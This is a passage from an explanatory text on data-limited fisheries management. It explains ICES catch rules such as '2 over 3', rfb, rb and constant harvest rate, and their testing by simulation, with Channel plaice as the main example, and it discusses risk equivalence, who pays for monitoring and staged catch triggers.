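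Caddy also suggested that a quota should rise by no more than about 20% a year after good news, but fall by at least 40% after evidence of decline. A 40% cut would reduce a quota of 1,000 tonnes to 600 in one year, and recovery would take three years of 20% rises. The aim was to counteract a ratchet that Caddy had described in 1984, in which fishing effort keeps growing while the stock declines.

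### The "2 over 3" rule

In 2012 ICES adopted a simpler method for stocks in its category 3, which have a reliable index but no full assessment. Scientists divide the average of the last two index values by the average of the three before them, then multiply the previous catch advice by that ratio. If the index averaged 50 kilograms per hour for three years and 45 for the next two, the ratio is 0.9 and the advice falls by 10%.

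Survey results are noisy, so ICES limited each change in its catch advice to 20% in either direction, a limit it called an uncertainty cap. It also applied a precautionary buffer, a further cut of 20%, to stocks whose condition was poor or unknown. ICES explains that without the buffer, the advised catch could have been higher than under its earlier approach, or higher than the European Commission's annual quota cuts of up to 30% would have allowed.

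The rule had no target. The invented stock yields 750 tonnes a year at a biomass of 2,500 tonnes with an F of 0.3, and also at 7,500 tonnes with an F of 0.1. The index is flat in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the advised catch stays at 750 tonnes. The stock could yield 1,000 tonnes a year if it recovered from 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, but the ratio would not reduce the catch to allow that recovery. Only the buffer would help, by cutting the catch to 600 tonnes, and it would make the same cut for the healthy stock at 7,500 tonnes.

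If the index falls by 10%, the advised catch falls by 10% too, so fishing mortality stays roughly the same. Boats that were fishing a stock too hard will therefore keep doing so, with smaller catches.

ICES's *Tenth Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history* (2020) reported that the rule had consistently performed worse than the alternatives and had been meant only as an interim solution. ICES first used the replacements in 2021, according to Amorim and colleagues, so the rule had lasted nine years.

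### The rfb rule

The main replacement keeps the old ratio and adds three factors:

new advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m

Here r is the "2 over 3" ratio, not the growth rate in the Schaefer model. The factor f compares the length of the fish in the catch with a reference length, b reduces the advised catch when the index is very low, and m is a fixed multiplier below one. ICES gives this advice every two years.

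To calculate f, scientists first find the length at first capture, Lc, because boats catch smaller fish too erratically for their lengths to be informative. They define it as the shortest length class with at least half as many fish as the most common class. They then average the lengths of all fish above Lc and divide by the reference length:

reference length = 0.75 × Lc + 0.25 × L∞

L∞ is the length that an average fish would approach if it lived indefinitely. The formula comes from an older relation between total mortality, Z, and the mean length, L, of fish above Lc:

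Z = K × (L∞ − L) / (L − Lc)

where K is the growth coefficient, which measures how quickly fish approach L∞. Suppose that F at the maximum sustainable yield equals natural mortality, M, as some of the default rules assume, and that M is 1.5 times K. Total mortality is then 2M, or 3K. Putting 3K into the relation and solving for L gives the reference length. A mean length below it suggests that F is above M, so f is below one and the advice falls.

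The factor b is the latest index value divided by a trigger, capped at one. By default, the trigger is 1.4 times the lowest index value on record. It should mark roughly half of BMSY, but the lowest value is a convenient substitute that can set the trigger too high or too low. If boats have never fished the stock heavily, the lowest value may still represent plenty of fish, and ICES warns that the rule may then be too cautious. The trigger will be too low to protect a stock that was already severely depleted when the survey began.

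The multiplier, m, is 0.95 for stocks with K below 0.2 a year and 0.90 for stocks with K from 0.2 to 0.32. ICES chose these values by simulation to keep the risk of falling below the biomass limit to about 5%. According to *cat3advice* (Fischer, 2025), a guide to software for applying the rules, m has the same effect as a longer reference length, so it does not reduce the catch indefinitely. When the index is stable and above the trigger, the advice stops changing once f × m equals one. With an m of 0.95, this happens when the fish are on average about 5% longer than the reference length.

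Small differences in m can matter a great deal. Suppose fish in the invented stock have an L∞ of 60 centimetres and boats start catching them at 30. The reference length is 37.5 centimetres. But M and K are both 0.2 for this stock, so M is not 1.5 times K, and the correct length for F = M would be 40 centimetres. The older relation shows where the advice would settle with different multipliers:

| m | Mean length at which the advice is steady (cm) | F at that length |
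|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 39.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 41.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 46.9 | None |

Without a multiplier, the rule would let F stay at 0.4, which is twice FMSY and would wipe out the stock in the Schaefer model. With the current multiplier for this growth rate, 0.90, F would settle at 0.11, and the catch would be about 18% below its maximum. In 2020 ICES recommended a multiplier of 0.80 for such stocks. With that multiplier, the advised catch would stop falling only if the fish averaged 46.9 centimetres. Fish in the invented stock would average 45 centimetres even if nobody fished them, so the advised catch would eventually shrink towards zero.

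Scientists may calculate the reference length from a stock's own ratios. But Fischer says simulations of that stock should support any departure from the defaults, and few poorly known stocks have had such simulations.

### Values that scientists set only once

Scientists calculate the trigger and the reference length in the first year they apply the rule, then keep them fixed. They should change Lc only if the fishery or the data change substantially. Each time they apply the rule, they update only the previous advice, the index values and the mean length of the catch.

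A fixed trigger doesn't fall with the stock, so the advised catch is cut further as the stock declines. Suppose the lowest index value on record is 0.28, so the trigger is 0.39, and the index then falls to 0.20. With the fixed trigger, b is 0.51, which roughly halves the advised catch. If scientists recalculated the trigger from the new low, it would fall to 0.28 and b would be 0.71. With recalculation, b would be 0.71 at every new record low, however few fish were left.

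The argument for keeping the reference length fixed is weaker, because better samples can improve the estimate of Lc even when the stock hasn't changed. Amaro and colleagues report that scientists working on two herring stocks had recalculated Lc and the reference length every year, contrary to the software's documentation. Changing this practice would alter the advice in some cases. In 2025, experts on sharks and rays asked whether to recalculate Lc now that they had longer records. The workshop had no time to answer fully, but its draft reply left the decision to the experts on each stock.

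### Plaice in the western English Channel

Fischer demonstrates the rule with plaice, a flatfish, in the western English Channel. Scientists made the calculation in 2022 for catches in 2023 and 2024:

| Quantity | Data | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Previous advice | For 2022 | 1,742 tonnes |
| r | Index average of 0.81 in 2020–2021 and 1.10 in 2017–2019 | 0.74 |
| f | Mean length of 319 mm, reference length of 344 mm | 0.93 |
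| b | Latest index of 1.03, trigger of 0.39 | 1 |
| m | Slow-growing stock | 0.95 |
| Product, from unrounded factors | | 1,134 tonnes |
| Advice after the limit on cuts | | 1,219 tonnes |

The index rose by more than 70%, from 0.60 in 2020 to 1.03 in 2021, but r still implied a 26% cut because it compares averages. The cut turned out to be sensible, since the next two surveys gave only 0.76 and 0.68. But because of the two-year cycle, the advice for 2024 still depended on surveys that ended in 2021, and scientists could not use the lower values until they prepared the advice for 2025.

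The mean length was below the reference length in all eight years from 2014 to 2021. In 2021 it was only 7% below, but the relation between length and mortality implies that F was about twice M. The factor f therefore responds only weakly to heavy fishing in any one year, but it cuts the advice again every two years until the fish are longer. A good year for young fish can also temporarily lower the mean length, even if fishing has not increased.

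### When the stability clause overrides the result

The last step in the plaice calculation is a stability clause, which prevents the advice from rising by more than 20% or falling by more than 30%. The four factors together gave a cut of 35%. The clause limited the cut to 30%, which added 86 tonnes a year to the advised catch. In this round, that more than offset the 60 tonnes removed by the multiplier m, which is there for safety.

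ICES applied the clause and the multiplier together in its simulations, so its estimate of risk is for the whole rule rather than for the 1,134 tonnes. Using the clause therefore does not mean that ICES knowingly gave unsafe advice. The clause delays a cut rather than cancelling it, because the next calculation starts from 1,219 tonnes and can lower the advice to 853. This gives fishers some time to adjust and prevents one bad survey from ruining them.

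But a cut of 30% every two years is only about 16% a year. If a stock shrinks faster than that, the advised catch falls more slowly than the stock, and fishing mortality rises even if every boat keeps to the advice. ICES also found that when scientists tuned the rule to individual stocks, the best versions used more recent data and had effectively no limits on how much the advice could change. It recommends such versions only for stocks that scientists have simulated.

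Caddy proposed nearly the opposite for declining stocks, a cut of at least 40%, which would have brought the plaice advice down to 1,045 tonnes or less. Caddy wanted managers to act strongly enough on bad news, while the clause protects fishers from bad news that may be only noise. The plaice index is so erratic that managers could make either mistake.

ICES switches the clause off when the index is below the trigger and b is therefore less than one. Near the trigger, a drop in the index far smaller than the error in any survey can therefore cut the advised catch by more than a quarter. Suppose the previous advice was 1,000 tonnes, r is 0.6, f is 0.9 and m is 0.95. If the index is exactly at the trigger, the product is 513 tonnes and the clause raises it to 700. If the index is 1% lower, the clause no longer applies and the advice is 508 tonnes.

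The limit on increases no longer applies either. If the index spent three years at half the trigger and then two years at 90% of it, r would be 1.8 and b 0.9. With f at 1 and m at 0.95, the advice would rise by 54% while the index was still below the trigger.

Setting the trigger too low therefore prevents both the reduction for low biomass and the removal of the clause. Scientists later raised the trigger for the Channel plaice from 1.4 times the lowest index value to 3.7 times, or about 1.04. They chose this figure for a different rule, but it shows how much the advice depends on the default. With a trigger of 1.04 in 2022, b would have been 0.99, the clause would not have applied and the advice would have been about 1,124 tonnes.

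The advice also has an effect only if it limits what boats catch. ICES's *Plaice (Pleuronectes platessa) in Division 7.e (western English Channel)* (2025) lists advice that rose by 20% a year from 2016 to 2018 and reached 3,648 tonnes in 2019, although the index had peaked in 2014. Boats caught only 2,157 tonnes in 2019. ICES cut the advice to 2,721 tonnes for 2020, but this was still well above that year's catch of 1,906. In 2023, boats exceeded the advice, catching 1,660 tonnes against an advised 1,219. The excess was about five times the 86 tonnes that the clause had added.

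For this reason, scientists may start from the average catch of recent years instead of the previous advice if the two are very different. For plaice in 2022, the three-year average was 1,865 tonnes. Catch figures can change too. In 2025 ICES raised its estimate of the 2021 catch from 1,615 tonnes to 3,090, mainly because its estimate of discarded fish rose from 211 tonnes to 1,677.

### Stocks without length data

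If scientists have an index but no reliable lengths, they can leave out f. The result is the rb rule:

new advice = previous advice × r × b × m

Without f, the rule again has no target, so ICES compensates by setting m to 0.5 for every stock. This multiplier does shrink the catch continually, because the index has to double between the two averaging periods to keep the advice unchanged. If the index stays flat and above the trigger, the formula halves the advice, but the stability clause limits the cut to 30%. Advice of 1,000 tonnes would fall to 700, 490, 343 and then 240 tonnes over eight years.

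For the Channel plaice, the rb formula gives 643 tonnes, little more than half the result of the rfb rule. But the clause raises both to 1,219 tonnes, so the lack of length data would have made no difference to the catch in the first round.

Amorim and colleagues describe the rb rule as a "method of last resort". Their workshop discussed a milder multiplier for slow-growing stocks but could not agree on one. It concluded that scientists should collect length data and stop using the rule. One year of length data may be enough to switch to another method. The harsh multiplier could encourage data collection, since fishers who want higher catches have a reason to let scientists measure their fish.

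Both the rfb and rb rules multiply the previous advice, so once the advice is zero, it stays at zero. In 2023, the advice for starry ray in the North Sea and neighbouring waters stayed at zero even though boats were catching several hundred tonnes a year, mostly as discards. ICES intended this, because the EU and the UK prohibit landing the species. For other stocks, the workshop tested restarting the rule from half the average catch in years when the fish were at least as long as the reference length. In simulations, this did not increase the risk on average.

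### A constant harvest rate

The chr rule avoids the problem because it does not start from the previous advice. Scientists multiply the latest index value by a target harvest rate:

new advice = latest index × target rate × b × m

The rate is the catch in tonnes divided by the index. It is relative because nobody knows the total biomass. To set the target, scientists average the harvest rates from past years in which the mean length was above the reference length, which suggests that fishing was light enough. They do this once and need no length data afterwards. The default m is 0.5, and the stability clause applies as before. Here m only lowers the target rate, so it does not reduce the catch every time as it does in the rb rule.

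The default method fails if boats have fished a stock too hard throughout the record. The Channel plaice never reached their reference length of 344 millimetres, so no year could be used to set a target. To show the arithmetic, Fischer lowers the reference length to 330 millimetres. The years 2016 and 2019 then qualify, with an average rate of 2,212 tonnes per unit of the index. Multiplying this rate by 1.03 and 0.5 gives 1,138 tonnes, almost the same as the result from the rfb rule, and the clause again raises it to 1,219 tonnes.

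Because the rule uses the level of the index rather than a trend, it can raise catches quickly when a stock recovers, but it also passes on more of the noise in the index. The jump in the plaice index between 2020 and 2021 would have raised the calculated catch by more than 70%.

ICES now uses a version of this rule for the Channel plaice. Scientists reviewed the stock in 2024 and found its boundaries, migration, catches and natural mortality too uncertain for a full assessment. Instead, they ran simulations of this particular stock to choose the target rate and the trigger, and they average the last two index values to reduce noise. For 2026 and 2027, the calculation is

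0.73 × 1,424 × 0.70 × 1 = 722 tonnes (from unrounded values)

This figure counts only the fish that die. ICES assumes half the discarded plaice survive, and adding those survivors brings the total advised catch to 872 tonnes a year. The stability clause did not apply because the index was below the new trigger. Under the old default trigger of 0.39, the same index would have counted as high enough to be safe.

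### Which rule applies to which stock

If scientists can fit an acceptable production model to the catches and the index, ICES uses that model instead of these rules. Otherwise, the choice depends on the data and on how fast the fish grow. The multipliers below follow the 2025 guidelines, and the growth limits date from the 2020 workshop:

| Rule | Data needed | Growth coefficient, K | m | Advice lasts |
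|---|---|---|---|---|
| rfb | Index and regular length samples | Below 0.32 | 0.95 or 0.90 | Two years |
| chr | Index, and lengths to set the target | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.5 | One year |
| rb | Index only | Any except short-lived stocks | 0.5 | Two years |

These conditions apply to the default versions. Scientists can use other settings if they simulate the particular stock, as they did for the slow-growing Channel plaice, whose chr rule has an m of 1 and gives advice for two years. ICES does not allow the rfb rule for faster-growing fish because it carried a high risk for them in simulations.

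Stocks with a K of 0.45 or more, such as many sprat and sardine, need rules that respond within a year. The preferred choice is a constant harvest rate that scientists have tuned to the stock. If they know too little to do that, ICES's *Workshop on Data-limited Stocks of Short-lived Species (WKDLSSLS2)* recommends comparing the latest index value with the average of the two before it and allowing the catch to change by up to 80% in either direction. The workshop called this rule provisional and, unusually, set a time frame for it, advising managers to aim to replace it within about ten years because it tends to reduce catches over time.

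## Testing provisional rules by simulation and choosing the margin of caution

ICES chose the multipliers and growth limits in these rules by testing the rules on computer-simulated fish stocks, a method called management strategy evaluation. A trial on real fish would take decades, and a bad rule could wipe out the stock before anyone noticed the fault.

### How a simulation works

A test has five steps:

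1. Scientists build an artificial stock from figures for growth, natural mortality, age at maturity and recruitment.
2. They give it a fishing history, which determines whether it is healthy or depleted when the rule starts.
3. The computer adds a random error to the true biomass to produce a survey result.
4. Scientists apply the rule to the survey result, and the computer removes the resulting catch from the true stock. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every year of the test.
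5. After several decades, scientists count the years in which the true biomass was below its limit. They repeat the whole run hundreds of times with different errors and different recruitment.

The table shows five years of one run. The invented stock starts at 2,500 tonnes, its limit is 2,000 tonnes, and the rule sets the catch at 30% of the survey estimate. To keep the example short, only the survey error is random. All figures are in tonnes:

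| Year | True biomass | Survey estimate | Catch | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 3,250 | 975 | 750 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 2,048 | 614 | 703 |
| 3 | 2,364 | 3,310 | 993 | 722 |
| 4 | 2,093 | 2,616 | 785 | 662 |
| 5 | 1,970 | 1,576 | 473 | 633 |

A calculation without survey error would show no danger, because the catch would equal the surplus of 750 tonnes every year and the stock would stay at 2,500 tonnes. In this run, the survey estimate was too high in three of the first four years, and by year 5 the stock had fallen below its limit.

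A test with 500 runs of 50 years each produces 25,000 simulated years, and a rule meets ICES's 5% standard if the stock is below the limit in no more than 1,250 of them. The total could reach 1,250 if 25 of the 500 simulated stocks were below the limit for all 50 years, or if every stock was below it for two or three years. Both count as a 5% risk, though managers would probably regard them as very different outcomes.

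### Tests on 29 artificial stocks

Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Using a genetic algorithm to optimize a data-limited catch rule*, tested the rfb rule on 29 simulated stocks with growth coefficients (K) from 0.08 to 1.0 a year. They simulated each stock 500 times, each time with 100 years of fishing followed by 50 years under the rule. The survey and length data typically had errors of about 20%.

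In one version of the history, boats fished at half of FMSY for 75 years, then steadily increased fishing over the next 25 years to 80% of the rate that would eventually wipe out the stock. For the invented stock, fishing mortality would rise from 0.1 to 0.32. In the other version, fishing pressure rose or fell at random, so some stocks were in good condition when the rule started and others were not.

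Fischer reported earlier tests of the rule in *Linking the performance of a data-limited empirical catch rule to life-history traits*. The growth parameter K mattered more to the rule's success than any other trait, and Fischer advised against using the rule for stocks with a K of 0.32 or more. Most slower-growing stocks stayed at or above BMSY, while many faster-growing ones risked collapse. The boundary is approximate, since the rule worked for turbot but failed for tub gurnard, although both had a K of 0.32.

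One reason is that fast-growing stocks change a lot from year to year, while the rule relied on a year-old survey and then fixed the catch for two years. To see whether better settings would help, Fischer and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The computer started with 100 versions of the rule, which differed in eight settings such as the age of the survey data, the weight of each factor and the multiplier. It ran the full simulation for each version and gave high scores to those that kept biomass and catch close to their MSY levels, risk low and catches stable. It then combined the best versions, made random changes and repeated the process until the scores stopped improving.

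Tuning improved the score by 68% for the slow-growing group and 67% for the medium group, but only 28% for the fast-growing group. Most of the tuned versions used the latest survey, so old data cannot be the main reason why the rule fails for fast-growing fish. The untuned rule left pollack (K = 0.19) at about 1.5 times BMSY, which wastes catch. Tuning brought the stock close to BMSY. Updating the pollack advice every year instead of every two years made the score 20% worse, partly because the score is higher when catches are stable.

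Fischer and colleagues also tested the old "2 over 3" rule and found that its results depended heavily on the fishing history. It seemed to do better than the untuned rfb rule for most stocks, but it left many stocks at high risk after the long rise in fishing. The rfb rule gave similar results with both histories. Managers of a poorly known stock usually cannot tell which history applies to it, so they need a rule that works with either. Fischer and colleagues recommended that ICES phase out the "2 over 3" rule, but warned that neither rule suits fast-growing stocks.

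### Calibrating the multipliers

*Consideration of risk limits for fisheries management with limited data* (Fischer, 2021) reports that neither the "2 over 3" rule nor the untuned rfb rule met the 5% standard. The rfb rule therefore needed a margin of safety before ICES could use it widely. At a 2020 workshop, ICES scientists repeated the search with a heavy penalty for any version whose risk exceeded 5%. They found that lowering the multiplier was enough to meet the standard, even with every other setting at its default.

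To calibrate the rule, scientists run it with smaller and smaller multipliers and keep the largest one that holds the risk to about 5%. Because the rule's performance depends on growth, ICES has two multipliers, 0.95 for slow-growing stocks and 0.90 for medium ones. For faster-growing stocks, the rule met the risk limit only when it allowed little or no catch, so no multiplier made it workable.

When Fischer and colleagues tuned the rule without a strict limit on risk, the best multiplier was 1.00 for the slow-growing group and 1.07 for the medium group. The reduction below one therefore comes mainly from the 5% standard, and a different standard would have produced different multipliers.

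Fischer calls that standard the "magic 5%" in his slides. A simulated risk depends on choices scientists make before the test, including the length of the run, the stock's starting condition, the size of the survey errors and the definition of the biomass limit. Suppose a stock starts below its limit, takes five years to recover and never falls below it again. The rule fails in a 50-year run, where the risk is 10%, but passes in a 100-year run, where the risk is 5%.

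### The 20% buffer

ICES added the 20% precautionary buffer to the "2 over 3" rule without first testing it by simulation. In 2016 ICES quoted Carl O'Brien, who co-chaired its workshops on data-limited stocks, as saying that "we arbitrarily assumed a 20 percent buffer". By then, scientists had simulated buffers of different sizes, and O'Brien reported that 25% would be safer. If the previous advice was 1,000 tonnes, the larger buffer would cut it by 250 tonnes instead of 200.

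ICES still used a 20% buffer when Fischer and colleagues described the system in 2021. The size of the buffer may have mattered less than knowing when to apply it. Scientists often judged a stock's condition by fitting a production model. In the 2016 simulations, which ran 36 million such assessments across 12 stocks, the model was right 99% of the time when a stock was in good condition but only 42% of the time when it was in bad condition. If scientists apply a 20% buffer whenever the model detects a problem, the average cut for a stock in bad condition is 8.4%. A 25% buffer would raise that to 10.5%, while perfect detection with the 20% buffer would raise it to 20%.

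The same simulations tested other rules of thumb. Fishing at three quarters of natural mortality, M, carried less risk than fishing at M and gave more stable catches. Scientists advising on sharks and rays had increasingly compared the last three survey values with the five before them, because a longer series seemed more suitable for animals that reproduce slowly. O'Brien said this rule was riskier than "2 over 3".

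### Simple rules and fuller assessments

Researchers can also use simulation to compare methods that need different amounts of data. Carruthers, Punt and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating methods for setting catch limits in data-limited fisheries*, tested 25 methods. Nine were in use in American fisheries, 12 were alternatives from the scientific literature, and four were benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks kept the catch or the fishing effort at its current level, and two used a simple stock assessment.

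In these simulations, catch-only methods often did worse than leaving fishing at its current level. Only methods that took account of changes in abundance or depletion worked well for stocks that were already small. Some methods used in the United States assume that the stock is at 40% of B0, whatever its real condition. Suppose the invented stock has fallen to 1,500 tonnes and scientists know its B0 and FMSY exactly. With an assumed biomass of 4,000 tonnes, the overfishing limit is 800 tonnes. The strictest adjustment in the comparison, a factor of 0.694, reduces this to 555 tonnes, but the stock produces only 510, so it keeps shrinking. With the true biomass, the limit would be 300 tonnes even before any adjustment.

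The assessment in this comparison used records of catch and fishing effort, but it did not necessarily do better than simpler methods that used fewer data. A more elaborate model adds little if its data contain little information about how many fish there are now. However, Carruthers and colleagues also found that information on depletion, past effort or current abundance was very valuable where managers had only catches.

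They left out the scoring system that Free and colleagues later tested on 193 real stocks, because they could not find a defensible way to simulate experts' judgements. Instead, they tested its multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2 with an imperfect estimate of depletion. A rule that relies heavily on judgement may work well in practice, but scientists cannot test it by simulation beforehand.

Geromont and Butterworth (2015), in *Generic management procedures for data poor fisheries*, tested rules from a harder starting point, using severely depleted stocks of medium productivity. As expected, rules with an abundance index did somewhat better than those without one. But the rules without an index still did "surprisingly well" under a wide range of assumptions, and Geromont and Butterworth concluded that simple rules could at least provide fairly stable, sustainable catches. Their results are more encouraging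 than those of Carruthers and colleagues, although the two studies tested different rules on different stocks. Fischer and colleagues cite work by both teams as evidence that simple rules sometimes perform at least as well as full assessments.

Another weakness of catch-only rules is that using catches to manage a stock makes the catch record less informative (Kokkalis, Mildenberger and Berg, 2024, *Robust management procedures and advice for data limited stocks*). If a limit holds the catch at 500 tonnes, later catches reflect the limit and no longer show how many fish there are. Kokkalis and colleagues advise against using such methods for management at all.

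### The same risk at every level of knowledge

A poorly known stock should be in no more danger than a well-studied one. Fisheries scientists call this aim risk equivalence. An estimate based on few data is more likely to be badly wrong, so managers have to set a lower catch to keep the risk the same.

If scientists can fit a production model, they can calculate this reduction directly. The model gives a range of possible catches at the intended fishing rate, and they choose a point below the middle of that range. Suppose the middle estimate is 1,000 tonnes for each of two stocks, but the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.2 for the well-measured stock and 0.5 for the other:

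| Percentile chosen | Well-measured stock (tonnes) | Poorly measured stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45th | 975 | 939 |
| 30th | 900 | 769 |
| 15th | 813 | 596 |

At the 30th percentile, each stock has a 30% chance that the advised catch is too high for the intended rate. The lack of data reduces the advised catch by 131 tonnes a year, and the fleet would gain that amount from a survey that made the second stock as well measured as the first. *Workshop on Data-Limited Stocks of Short-Lived Species* (Brooks, Citores and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of more than 80 rules of this type on simulated anchovy, haddock and Greenland halibut stocks. Percentiles between the 15th and the 45th performed best.

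The rfb rule cannot adjust itself in this way, because it does not estimate how uncertain the advice is. Its multiplier depends only on growth, so two stocks with a K of 0.15 both get 0.95, even if one has a precise 40-year survey and the other has an erratic eight-year survey. Their risks are therefore unlikely to be equal.

*Risk equivalence in data-limited and data-rich fisheries management* (Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) checked whether ICES's new rules meet the aim for plaice, cod and herring. It simulated managing each species with the simple rules and with a full assessment. The simple rules did not lead to a higher risk of depletion, but the default versions gave smaller catches. After scientists tuned the rules to each stock, catches were comparable to those from the full assessment. The full assessment could also become too risky if scientists set its reference points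 badly.

On this evidence, ICES has roughly achieved risk equivalence for stocks with a usable survey, although three species are a small sample. It has not done so for stocks with only catch records, because the periodic 20% cuts described earlier left some simulated stocks with a risk above 50%. Amaro and colleagues report that two possible replacements, which both need length data as well as catches, were still under development in 2025. Their workshop also confirmed an earlier recommendation to use more cautious rules for unproductive stocks such as deep-sea fish, for which the default margin may be too small.

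### What the caution costs

The loss of catch depends on how scientists reduce the risk. In the pollack simulations, lowering the multiplier was enough to meet the 5% standard, but the stock then grew well beyond BMSY and the catch was low. Adjusting the rule's other settings as well recovered part of the lost catch at the same risk. Better settings can make more of the cuts when the stock is in danger, whereas a lower multiplier reduces the advised catch regardless of the stock's condition.

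*Application of explicit precautionary principles in data-limited fisheries management*, a 2021 paper from the same research, also found that stricter risk limits can reduce catches. It recommends explicit limits to prevent overfishing, but cautions against choosing them arbitrarily, without first analysing their effect on yields. Kokkalis and colleagues go further and consider advice for data-limited stocks often "overly precautionary". That criticism is fair when a default rule is applied to a healthy stock, but if the stock's condition is unknown, nobody can say in advance which part of the margin is unnecessary.

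### Artificial stocks with borrowed biology

These simulations have a basic weakness. If scientists knew enough about a stock to simulate it accurately, they could usually assess it and would not need a simple rule. Fischer and colleagues built their 29 simulated stocks from growth and other traits because no full assessments existed, and they invented the fishing histories. They say the simulated stocks may not exactly represent the real ones.

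An error in the borrowed biology can therefore affect the rule and its test in the same way. The default reference length in the rfb rule assumes that natural mortality (M) is 1.5 times K. If scientists used that ratio to simulate the invented stock, they would give it an M of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The reference length would then appear correct, and the test could not reveal the mistake.

The biomass limit also depends on the steepness assumed. Fischer and colleagues put the limit at the spawning biomass where recruitment is 30% below normal. In the Beverton–Holt model, that is 16% of B0 if steepness is 0.75 and 37% if steepness is 0.5. For the invented stock, the limit would be about 1,630 or 3,680 tonnes. A stock of 2,500 tonnes would count as safe in a simulation that assumed a steepness of 0.75 and as a failure in one that assumed 0.5.

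Survey errors may also be larger than scientists assume. With the errors that Fischer and colleagues simulated, the index for an unchanged stock would jump as much as the Channel plaice index did in 2021 only about once in 35 pairs of surveys. The plaice stock may really have grown, but the index fell in the next two surveys, which suggests that this survey is noisier than the simulated ones.

The length of the time step can also affect a simulation's results. Most simulations use annual steps, although sprat can grow, and die in large numbers, within a few months. Brooks and colleagues report that annual models probably underestimate the risk of high harvest rates and overestimate the catch from low ones. Scientists therefore built a model with seasonal steps for sprat in the English Channel, and its results supported the existing harvest rate of 8.57% of the survey biomass.

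Scientists can partly guard against wrong assumptions by testing a rule on several simulated versions of the same stock, with different values for mortality, steepness and survey error. *Performance review of simple management procedures* (Carruthers, Kell and colleagues, 2015), for example, varied the quality of the data and the starting depletion, and included runs of good or bad years for young fish. A rule that works in every version is a safer choice than one that works only in the most likely version. Simulations also rank two rules more reliably than they estimate the exact risk of either, because both rules are tested under the same assumptions.

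### Choosing a rule

The simulations give managers a reasonable starting point:

| Stock | Rule with the best support | Rule to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or medium growth, with a survey and lengths | rfb, tuned to the stock if possible | "2 over 3" |
| K from 0.32 to about 0.45, with a survey | Constant harvest rate | rfb |
| Anchovy, sardine or sprat, with a survey | Constant harvest rate, tuned to the stock | Trend rule that limits changes to 20% |
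| Enough data for a production model | A percentile below the middle of the predicted catch | The middle of the predicted catch |
| Catches only, possibly depleted | A method that updates the estimate of depletion | Average of past catches |

Managers should not transfer a constant harvest rate from a slow-growing species to a fast-growing one. ICES tested random harvest rates on the faster-growing stocks, with 10,000 simulation runs, and found that the best rate was generally lower for those that grew fastest (its correlation with the growth coefficient, K, was −0.90). A manager would expect the opposite from the rule of thumb that FMSY equals natural mortality (M), since fast-growing fish usually have a high M.

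For short-lived fish without a tuned harvest rate, the provisional trend rule needs its wide limit, which lets the catch change by up to 80%. If a sardine stock halves in a year and the catch can fall by only 20%, fishing pressure rises by about 60%. In simulations, the wider limit and a cut in catch at low biomass brought the long-term risk to about 5% or less, but the medium-term risk was still as high as 20% for stocks previously fished at or above FMSY. Letting the catch rise by up to 400% prevented much of the gradual loss of catch under the rule, but may be unsafe for depleted stocks.

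The catch figure a rule starts from also needs to be chosen carefully. For sardine south and west of Britain and Ireland, the rule started by default from the average catch of the last two years. Boats had caught unusually little in those years, so the first catch advice was very low even though the stock was only moderately fished. Brooks and colleagues suggest that people who know the fishery should help choose the starting point. Fischer and colleagues recommend collecting more data on a stock before tuning the rest of a rule to it, so that the simulation depends less on borrowed values.

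## Monitoring a stock and revising its provisional limits

Simulations can show which rules are fairly safe for a poorly known stock, but finding out that a provisional value is wrong requires new data from the stock itself. Paragraph 6 of Annex II therefore requires states to monitor such a fishery more closely and to revise the value as information improves. Whether they do so depends largely on who pays for the data and what happens to the old value if nobody agrees on a new one.

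### What new data can replace

Logbooks are the cheapest source of data. Skippers record where they fished, for how long and what they caught. Observers on board check these records, measure samples of the catch and count what the crew throws back. Research surveys usually cost the most, but their results do not depend on where boats choose to fish. Each kind of data can replace a different borrowed or default value:

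| New data | Value it can replace |
|---|---|
| Logbooks | An average of past catches, if catch rates are reliable enough to serve as an index |
| Observer records | An assumed rate of discards |
| Lengths of fish in the catch | A guess at fishing pressure |
| Ages from ear bones | Growth and natural mortality borrowed from another stock |
| Repeated surveys | A guess at whether the stock is growing or shrinking |
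| Tagging, or a survey that counts animals | A borrowed density or biomass |

The Antarctic krill fishery shows why managers need observers as well as logbooks. According to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026), observers search 25-kilogram samples of krill and find fish in them more often than crews report. A manager with only the crews' records would underestimate how many fish the nets kill. The fishery's target for observer coverage rose from 30% in 2010 to 100% from the 2021 season.

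Surveys take years to reveal a trend. If a stock shrinks by 10% a year and each survey has an error of about 20%, scientists need about six annual surveys before the decline clearly exceeds the error. By then the stock has lost 41% of its weight. Three surveys at three-year intervals reveal the decline about as well with half as many trips, but the last one comes a year later, when the stock has lost 47%. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA, 2023) recommended a similar compromise for sea cucumbers in the Coral Sea, with surveys of key reefs at least once every three years.

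### Who pays for the data

Monitoring has to be worth its cost to somebody. Suppose a survey costs $300,000 and allows fishers to catch 50 more tonnes a year for three years. They recover the cost only if each extra tonne earns them at least $2,000 in profit. A low-value species may never earn that much, in which case the provisional limit stays unless the government pays for the survey.

Managers can give fishers a reason to pay for better data by keeping the catch limit low until those data arrive. AFMA's *Coral Sea Fishery Sea Cucumber Sector Harvest Strategy* (2025) sets a default catch below what the stocks produce each year. If research and monitoring increase, the fishery can move to a "higher information, higher catch level".

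Vessels that fish for toothfish in poorly known areas must tag some of their catch, but CCAMLR's summary of the rules for the main krill fishing area lists "no specific requirement" for research. CCAMLR's scientists consider regular acoustic surveys by fishing vessels essential for estimating how much krill there is. In 2023 they asked for long-term funding for monitoring, possibly with rewards for those who submit data. Two years later, CCAMLR still listed funding among the matters needing attention.

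### Staged catch triggers in the Coral Sea

Small fisheries can postpone most of this expense until catches grow. Dowling and colleagues developed strategies that do this for three Australian fisheries in *Developing harvest strategies for low-value and data-poor fisheries* (2008). Managers set a series of catch levels in advance. When the catch passes the first level, they must analyse the data they already have. At a higher level they must carry out an assessment, and at the highest level fishing stops.

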